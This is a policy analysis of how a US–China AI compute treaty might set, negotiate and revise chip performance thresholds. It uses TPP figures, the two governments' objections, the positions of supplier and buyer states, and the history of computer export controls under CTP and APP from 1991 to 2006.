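| Coverage threshold (TPP) | A's computing power covered | A's chips covered | B's computing power covered | B's chips covered |
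|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 90% | 90,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 4,800 | 100% | 162,000 | 67% | 200,000 |
| 1,600 | 100% | 162,000 | 89% | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 162,000 | 100% | 667,000 |

With a threshold of 15,000, State B could reach 10^27 FLOP in under six months using only uncovered chips, assuming 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. State A would need almost five years to do the same. With a threshold of 4,800, State B would still need only about 17 months.

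A low threshold shifts the burden to State B. At 1,600, State B must declare about two and a half times as many chips as State A, although its chips provide less computing power. Even then, its uncovered chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. The example counts only arithmetic, so it overstates what State B could do if its weaker chips have slow links or little memory.

### Why performance density tracks the manufacturing process

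A more advanced process makes transistors smaller, so a designer can fit more arithmetic units into each square millimetre. Each operation also takes less energy, so the chip can run more units at once without overheating. Both effects raise TPP for a given area.

Suppose a chip design with a TPP of 3,000 takes up 400 square millimetres on an advanced process and 800 on an older one. Both versions have the same peak computing power. The first has a performance density of 7.5 and falls under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph of the US entry. The second has a density of 3.75 and falls only under paragraph b.

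TSMC made NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 on successively newer processes, and performance density rose with each chip. The three have almost the same silicon area, but the H100 has nearly eight times the performance density of the V100. Better design accounts for part of the increase. Process alone doesn't determine density, since the L4 is from the same process generation as the H100 but has only a third of its density.

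A density test tends to place the heaviest duties on the state whose designers can use the best factories. Those factories are mostly in Taiwan, but American designers have the fullest access to them. Published estimates of the silicon area of Huawei's 910C imply a density of about 9, less than half the H100's. A treaty that covered only chips above a density of 15 would include the H100 and the B200 but leave out the 910C. The current American threshold of 5.92 covers all three.

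### The objections from Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to American limits on chips. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that China accused the United States of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI back. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that the Chinese delegation quickly turned the first official talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

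These statements concern export controls and AI diplomacy, so China's position on a treaty that used TPP can only be inferred. Its negotiators could fairly point out that the US government wrote the formula to restrict China and has changed the thresholds without consulting anyone else. They could add that Washington would learn from a register of chips how much Huawei produces. Outside estimates of that output now differ by more than a factor of two. American officials could use the production figures to target new sanctions.

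A performance threshold in an export control may prevent China from buying chips above it, but the same threshold in a treaty would require whoever owns those chips to declare them. If inspections were distributed according to Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of computing power, the United States would have about seven for each one in China. China therefore has more reason to object to American control over the definition of a covered chip than to the threshold itself.

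American officials have shown little sign of wanting a treaty on chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). If Washington did negotiate, it would probably object to a high threshold such as 4,800, which would leave out China's roughly 1.4 million H20s. Those chips have a combined capacity of about 210,000 H100-equivalents and, at 30 percent utilization, could in principle perform 10^27 FLOP in about six months.

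Huawei's larger systems raise the same problem at a higher threshold. A CloudMatrix 384 has nearly 300 H100-equivalents of computing power, yet none of its 910Cs reaches one H100-equivalent, the level at which countries would monitor sales under MIRI's draft. A threshold of 15,000 would leave out every 910C. If the 910D matches the H100, as CNAS assumes, the threshold would cover only that chip, or about 18 percent of Huawei's 2026 output by computing power under Bloomberg's forecast.

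The American objection is strong against a threshold of 15,000 but much weaker against one of 1,600. The lower threshold would cover the 910C and, if the treaty used TPP alone, the H20. At that level, the two governments would mostly argue about who defines and checks the ratings. A low training cap would reopen the dispute, because even a small stock of uncovered chips would matter.

### States that supply or buy chips

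Taiwan would do much of the practical work of a treaty, since inspectors would want to count chips at TSMC's plants. But it probably could not sign, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and most governments do not recognize it as a state. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an older agreement with Taipei and Washington, even though Taiwan lost its IAEA membership in the 1970s.

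South Korea makes memory and also manufactures and packages chips that others design, so unclear definitions put its companies at risk. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that the US rule of November 2026 sharply narrowed a fast track for approved packaging companies, and that this could hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers. South Korea would probably want a test that a factory can apply without knowing the customer's plans.

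A chip threshold would not cover the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which print chips but do no AI arithmetic. The Dutch government would have more at stake if the treaty also limited chip factory construction. Its influence may not last, because China has apparently built its own prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS.

The Gulf states mostly buy their accelerators, often recent American models, so almost any threshold would cover most of their AI computing power. They know that their supply depends on American decisions. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a license for the United Arab Emirates except in deals that involve only preapproved entities. Gulf governments might readily accept inspections if a treaty guaranteed deliveries in return, though this is an inference from their position as buyers.

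The rescinded Diffusion Rule set import quotas for India and the Gulf states but exempted Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory for recognizing only five nuclear powers. India would probably oppose any chip treaty that gave the United States and China permanently larger allowances.

### What negotiators could trade

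Members could set the threshold on total computing power by adding up the TPP of the chips in each state. A few strong chips would then count the same as many weak ones with the same total, so States A and B would get the same result. The November rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP is an official precedent for this method. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance workloads as a unit.

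If the total were a ceiling, states would argue over allowances instead of definitions. Epoch AI's shares imply about 10.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.5 million in China in January 2026. An equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up 86 percent of its stock, while a freeze would lock in the American lead. States could more easily agree on a total that only triggered duties. For instance, any state with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to declare all its chips above a low minimum TPP.

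Members would also have to decide which country's total a rented chip counts toward. If a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia, counting by location adds them to Malaysia's total, and counting by user adds them to China's. The American rule is based on the user's headquarters or parent company. Members could record both location and user, but cloud companies would then have to report on their customers.

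The two governments could choose a physical chip, test it together and define the threshold as a fraction of its performance, instead of adopting an American formula. MIRI's H100-equivalent already works roughly like this, although it relies on NVIDIA's published rate. Using a joint laboratory would be a concession by the United States, since the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts only American laboratories for its January 2026 licenses.

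The test would have to measure a chip's hardware performance separately from the quality of its software. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that the H200 has more mature software than Huawei's Ascend chips, but that the gap narrows when Chinese engineers tune a system closely. A government could submit a chip with badly tuned software to get a low score. It would be safer to set the threshold by theoretical peak rate and use the joint test to check that neither side had understated its chips' peak rates. Each side could tune the test program for the other's chip, if the makers were willing to reveal enough about their designs.

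A treaty could assign different duties to each tier. In the two-state example, requiring full monitoring at 15,000 and registration at 1,600 would leave State A with 90 percent of its computing power under full monitoring and State B with none. Washington would probably not accept this. Full monitoring of any site above 1,000 H100-equivalents would reduce the imbalance, since four CloudMatrix systems in one building would exceed that level. Tang and Tran describe a proposal to give NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation systems extra scrutiny in the cloud. A treaty that named a generation would single out American hardware, so a performance figure would be easier for both governments to defend.

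A state that accepted inspections could receive chips or cloud time for uses the treaty allows. This might attract buyers such as India and the Gulf states, but China has reasons to distrust such an offer. CNAS notes that the US government can change its January 2026 rule at any stage, and the licensed shipments stopped within the year. Cloud access is even easier to withdraw, because providers can revoke it in real time.

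China has also limited its own chip imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing sometimes approved purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese ones, under a "70:30" ratio. Supplying chips as compensation under a treaty could also be dangerous. The 890,000 H200s that the January rule would permit could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days at 30 percent utilization, so chips supplied this way would need the same monitoring as the rest.

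China could offer a long-term guarantee of gallium, germanium and antimony in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips in monitored data centers. Each side would then have something to lose by leaving. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting these minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. Neither government has publicly proposed such a deal, and the idea is only an inference from what each controls.

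A total that triggers duties looks like the best starting point, because neither country can avoid the duties by building weaker chips. But it requires an accurate count of those chips, and the uncertainty about Huawei's output suggests that inspectors would need access to the factories.

### The talks and the export rules in late 2026

The US–China dialogue has so far dealt with how governments and companies use AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to continue talks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted experts who did not expect comprehensive AI governance to be on the agenda. One of them, Paul Triolo, said the governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. That threshold would define how serious an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign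 website, must be to require notification.

On November 10, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. HeadTopics' account of the speech, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), does not mention any discussion of chip definitions. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

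Chips remained a source of friction. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US government announced its new limits on remote access, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the official Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. Trump suggested elsewhere that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would tie access to a chip to how it ranks against other chips at the time, rather than to a fixed TPP.

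The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) includes no new performance threshold for a single chip. Companies may comment on the rule, including its aggregate limit, until January 19, 2027.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Experts from both countries may have a better chance of agreeing on technical definitions in unofficial "Track Two" meetings, where they can test ideas without committing their governments. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in such meetings, told KPBS that years of these quiet discussions made possible the 2024 agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

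## Changing the threshold after the treaty takes effect

A threshold that the United States and China agreed on would start to go out of date within a year or two. Members will want to raise it because ordinary chips get faster, so a fixed number covers more laptops and gaming cards every year. But they will also want to lower it, because training gets more efficient and training a dangerous model takes fewer uncovered chips.

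Suppose ordinary chips improve by 36 percent a year while the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. Two years after a treaty set a threshold of 1,600 TPP, members would have to raise it to about 2,960 to keep exempting the same kinds of consumer device. To keep equally capable models out of reach of exempt chips, they would have to lower it to about 180.

### Computer thresholds from 1991 to 2006

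Export controls on computers provide the best long record of governments revising a performance threshold. In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed to control roughly the ten fastest computers by name, and any new ones above 100 million floating-point operations a second. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) predicted that desktop computers would pass that level within the year. The number of sites to police would then have grown from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

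In 1990, the United States and its allies adopted a new measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), through CoCom, their committee for coordinating Cold War export controls. CTP rates a whole computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, it adjusts for the number of bits in each operation. The table shows the main threshold increases that followed.

| Announced or agreed | Level in MTOPS | What the level governed |
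|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | US licenses for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | US licenses for all buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
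| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The level rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, or about 90 percent a year, though the thresholds in the table do not all apply to the same thing. Every change was an increase, so the record offers little evidence of how governments would manage a cut.

The increases often came late. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the government tended to postpone reviews until industry pressure built up. By 1993, the rules classed some desktop workstations as supercomputers, and an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton about this during a visit. Clinton's administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS but agreed on 1,500 in talks with Japan.

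Eventually the measure itself, CTP, went out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform in bulk for multimedia, so it overstated their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. CTP therefore ranked off-the-shelf machines alongside vector supercomputers, specialized designs that mattered more for national security. Officials had considered counting processors or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth, but these alternatives either were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

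The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit arithmetic. It is the sum of the processors' peak rates, each multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others, and is measured in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The Wassenaar Arrangement, the 40-state successor to CoCom, agreed on the formula in December 2005. The United States adopted it in April 2006, with a control level of 0.75 WT for a computer. At the 0.3 weight and NVIDIA's published rates, a single H100 scores about 20 WT, nearly 27 times that level.

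APP suited the scientific simulations that worried officials in 2006, but it would be a poor measure for an AI treaty because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. NVIDIA's H800 scores only about 0.3 WT because the company cut the chip's 64-bit performance. A treaty's revision procedure should therefore let members replace the measure as well as the threshold number.

Related limits can also diverge. Before the switch to APP, the basic multilateral limit for computer technology and software was still 28,000 MTOPS, although the limit for hardware had already reached 190,000, according to a rule in the Federal Register. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that officials had also repeatedly overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS while raising the main level. A compute treaty could avoid this by stating its thresholds for chips, groups and sales as multiples of one base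 figure.

### The interval between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether any threshold can work. Their lower bound is the highest performance that governments cannot effectively control, given a machine's size, sales volume, sources and distribution channels. Their upper bound is the performance needed by the least demanding worrying application above that level. A threshold below the lower bound burdens industry without stopping anyone, and one above the upper bound releases the machines that governments most want to withhold.

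In mid-1995, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One cluster of military research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another cluster, which included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, the lower bound would reach the start of the first cluster within about two years and the start of the second by about 1998.

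According to Georgia Tech, *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the October 1995 policy. The new 7,000 level for civilian buyers matched the start of the first cluster of applications. As the lower bound rose, the government kept the controls but moved the threshold past the applications that had justified it. Buyers could also link cheap machines together, which a limit on single computers did not prevent.

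According to the opening statement at a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, the 1995 change cut individual export licenses for supercomputers by almost 90 percent. Congress then learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers, and it gave the government a larger role in approving sales. The machines' contribution to weapons work is harder to establish.

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found controls still viable but much weaker. It had become difficult to name an application that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that hardware controls could severely delay. In fiscal year 2005, the Commerce Department approved only 13 license applications for high-performance computers, worth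 about $4.4 million, while the United States exported $46.5 billion worth of computers.

The same test works for AI chips. For a single chip, the RTX 5090 is a reasonable lower bound, because governments would struggle to control a gaming card once shops had sold it to the public. For groups of chips, satellites give a rough lower bound of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The upper bounds in the table assume a one-year run at 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The single-chip upper bounds also assume that a violator can gather 10,000 chips.

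| Training cap | Upper bound for one chip (TPP) | Above the RTX 5090's 6,704? | Upper bound for a group (H100-equivalents) | Above 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 169 | No | 107 | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,690 | No | 1,070 | No |
| 10^27 FLOP | 169,000 | Yes, 25-fold | 107,000 | Yes, 11-fold |

Only the highest cap leaves an interval, and it could close soon. If gaming cards improve by 36 percent a year and the computation needed to do what now takes 10^27 FLOP falls by two-thirds each year, the interval for single chips would close in about 2.3 years. If algorithms stopped improving, it would last more than ten years.

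The lower bound for groups depends on more than satellites. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten add that covert chip factories would eventually become feasible as the computation needed for a violation falls, but would still be easier to find than the data centers that used their chips.

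Treaty inspectors can record new chips as they leave the factory, before they spread, an advantage that computer controls lacked in the 1990s. The National Academies panel called a computer product an uncontrollable commodity if it met six of eight criteria, including sales of at least a million units, a price below $25,000 and a volume under one cubic metre. An H100 arguably meets six despite its higher price, but recording chips at the factory could still make it controllable.

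### Who may change the threshold

Wassenaar members change their shared control lists by consensus, which can be quick when they agree. The United States proposed the 0.75 WT level in April 2005, and the group accepted it that December. Each government then has to put the change into its own rules, which can take much longer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the United States needed a year to adopt Wassenaar's December 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS. *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* describes another increase, which members agreed on in December 2009, but the U.S. president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011.

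Requiring consensus can also lead to deadlock. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and since 2022 several governments have introduced their own new controls on advanced technology instead of waiting for all the members to agree. In a compute treaty, a government that benefited from the old threshold could keep it by withholding consent. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the effective computing power of the uncovered chips would triple with each year of deadlock.

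A national regulator can act without foreign consent, as the US government did when it told NVIDIA in April 2025 that the H20 needed a license. The United States also announced its October 1995 threshold increase before Japan had approved it, although their 1984 arrangement required Japan's assent. The danger is that a treaty member could change its own definition in the same way, leaving members with different duties for the same chip.

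Domestic checks can slow a regulator down. After 1997, the president had to report to Congress before raising the level above which exporters had to notify the government of sales to countries such as China. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that one increase took effect on February 28, 2001, after a 180-day wait. Congress had meanwhile shortened the wait to 60 days, and the next increase took effect on March 20, according to *High Performance Computer Export*, so the first lasted 20 days.

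Notice did not guarantee a good justification either. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the case for the 2002 increase focused on the availability of such computers and did not fully meet the law's requirements.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to definitions. Its director-general can change the training thresholds or the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can block approval.

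Under this procedure, hundreds of a country's laboratories could suddenly have new duties, and its government might suspect the director-general of acting for its rival. The Council appoints the director-general by consensus and can recall one, which should reduce that suspicion, but recall probably needs consensus too, which would let any one member block it. It is also unclear from the draft whether a member may use its general veto over the technical body during the thirty days.

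The deadlines are also mismatched. Countries have 120 days from the agreement's start to move their covered clusters into declared facilities, but the draft sets no separate period for clusters that a later threshold change brings in. If the same 120 days applied, an emergency cut to the threshold could lapse three months before owners had to comply. The cut would then be useful mainly for stopping new purchases and training runs.

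The treaty could limit the emergency power in advance, for example by letting the director-general cut the cluster limit by at most half in any year, and only after giving members the evidence. The cut could then stand unless the Council voted to reverse it, so the stricter limit would remain if the Council deadlocked. The United States and China might refuse to give up their vetoes, but with a cap on each change they would at least know the most they could lose. Ordinary revisions could follow a yearly review, since Goodman and colleagues considered a year the longest acceptable gap between reviews for computers.

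### Automatic formulas

A scheduled reduction would mean members didn't have to negotiate every change. Companies could plan for it, as they could with the rising quotas in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. But a schedule that matched a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed would cut a group limit of 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A single B200 would exceed the limit in the second year, and a single H100 in the third.

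Negotiators would also have to decide years ahead how fast the threshold should fall. The 95 percent confidence interval for past algorithmic progress runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so a threshold that kept pace would fall about sixfold over three years at the low end and 149-fold at the high end. A slower schedule with a fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but it would gradually allow more capable models.

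Indexing instead ties the threshold to a measured quantity. The National Academies panel wanted computer controls to track advances in technology, and it recommended seriously considering a threshold that would cover only the most powerful n percent of machines. This keeps ordinary products from becoming covered as they improve. However, the number of chips covered depends heavily on what counts as a machine. One percent of the world's 20.2 million AI accelerators is about 200,000 chips. If the total also includes 150 million gaming cards, one percent is 1.7 million.

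A percentage index also raises the threshold as hardware improves, so it would not suit a treaty with an absolute cap on training. The panel's other proposal, a sunset provision, has the same weakness. Controls on a product would end automatically after two years if it cost $4,000 or less and after ten if it cost $1 million or more, unless a government agency appealed. In a treaty, this provision would eventually end controls on the 4 million H100s and H200s that NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025. Together they have about 37 times the computing power needed for a year-long training run to 10^27 FLOP.

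Forecasts of chip performance can be used in place of measurements, but chipmakers often supply the forecasts. Wassenaar set its 2005 limit for computer technology and software at 0.04 WT after reviewing manufacturers' projections of the chips they would be making by the end of 2007. Under a treaty, a chipmaker that wanted a higher threshold would have a reason to project faster chips.

Members would need an index of training efficiency to lower a threshold automatically. A joint laboratory could measure each year how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score on a secret set of tests, and the thresholds would fall in proportion to that amount. The monitored training runs in MIRI's draft, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would supply some of the data. Scher and colleagues expect these runs to keep the technical body somewhat informed about algorithmic progress. But the index would miss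 methods that a violator kept secret, and developers who wanted a higher threshold could hold back their best methods.

Once the lower bound on the threshold exceeds the upper bound, no formula can satisfy both. Indexing the threshold to consumer hardware would then allow dangerous training, and indexing it to training efficiency would make it unenforceable. A treaty could use both indexes while there was still a gap between the bounds, and require members to meet when the gap was about to close. Members would then have to decide whether to regulate consumer chips, tighten restrictions on research, or accept more risk.

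### Chips sold before the threshold falls

Lowering a threshold imposes new duties on people who bought their chips lawfully. A cut from 4,800 to 1,600 TPP would cover about 6 million more accelerators, based on estimates for the end of 2025, and probably tens of millions of gaming cards. Scher and colleagues accept that their group limit might have to fall from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents. A laboratory with two eight-chip H100 servers would then own a covered cluster.

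Export controls have mostly avoided this problem because they apply to a chip when it crosses a border. The H800s that Chinese companies bought before the October 2023 rule stayed in their data centers. A treaty that exempted old chips in the same way would lower the threshold only for future sales, so the change could take years to have much effect. It would also encourage people to stockpile chips between the announcement of a lower threshold and its effective date.

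Covering existing chips at once would avoid this, but members would have to find them. The simplest way to prepare is to register chips when they are sold, including those well below the current threshold. Suppose the treaty required inspection from 4,800 TPP and registration from 1,000. If members later lowered the inspection threshold to 1,600, the authorities would already know who owned the newly covered chips. Chips sold before the treaty would still be missing from the register unless their owners had declared them.

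Owners would also need time to comply and perhaps compensation. Scher and colleagues describe staged deadlines for the first declarations, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another thirty for those above 10,000. Later cuts to the threshold could also start with the largest sites, although small owners would then have longer to hide their chips. If the new rules forced owners to give up hardware, the US government could take it for public purposes, but the Constitution would require it to compensate them.

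When a threshold rises, governments may lose track of the machines it no longer covers. After the American notification level rose to 85,000 MTOPS in March 2001, exporters no longer had to file reports after shipping less powerful computers under the license exception. If members of a compute treaty raised a threshold and later regretted it, they would have to search for chips they had once registered. They could avoid this by ending inspections of those chips but keeping them on the register.
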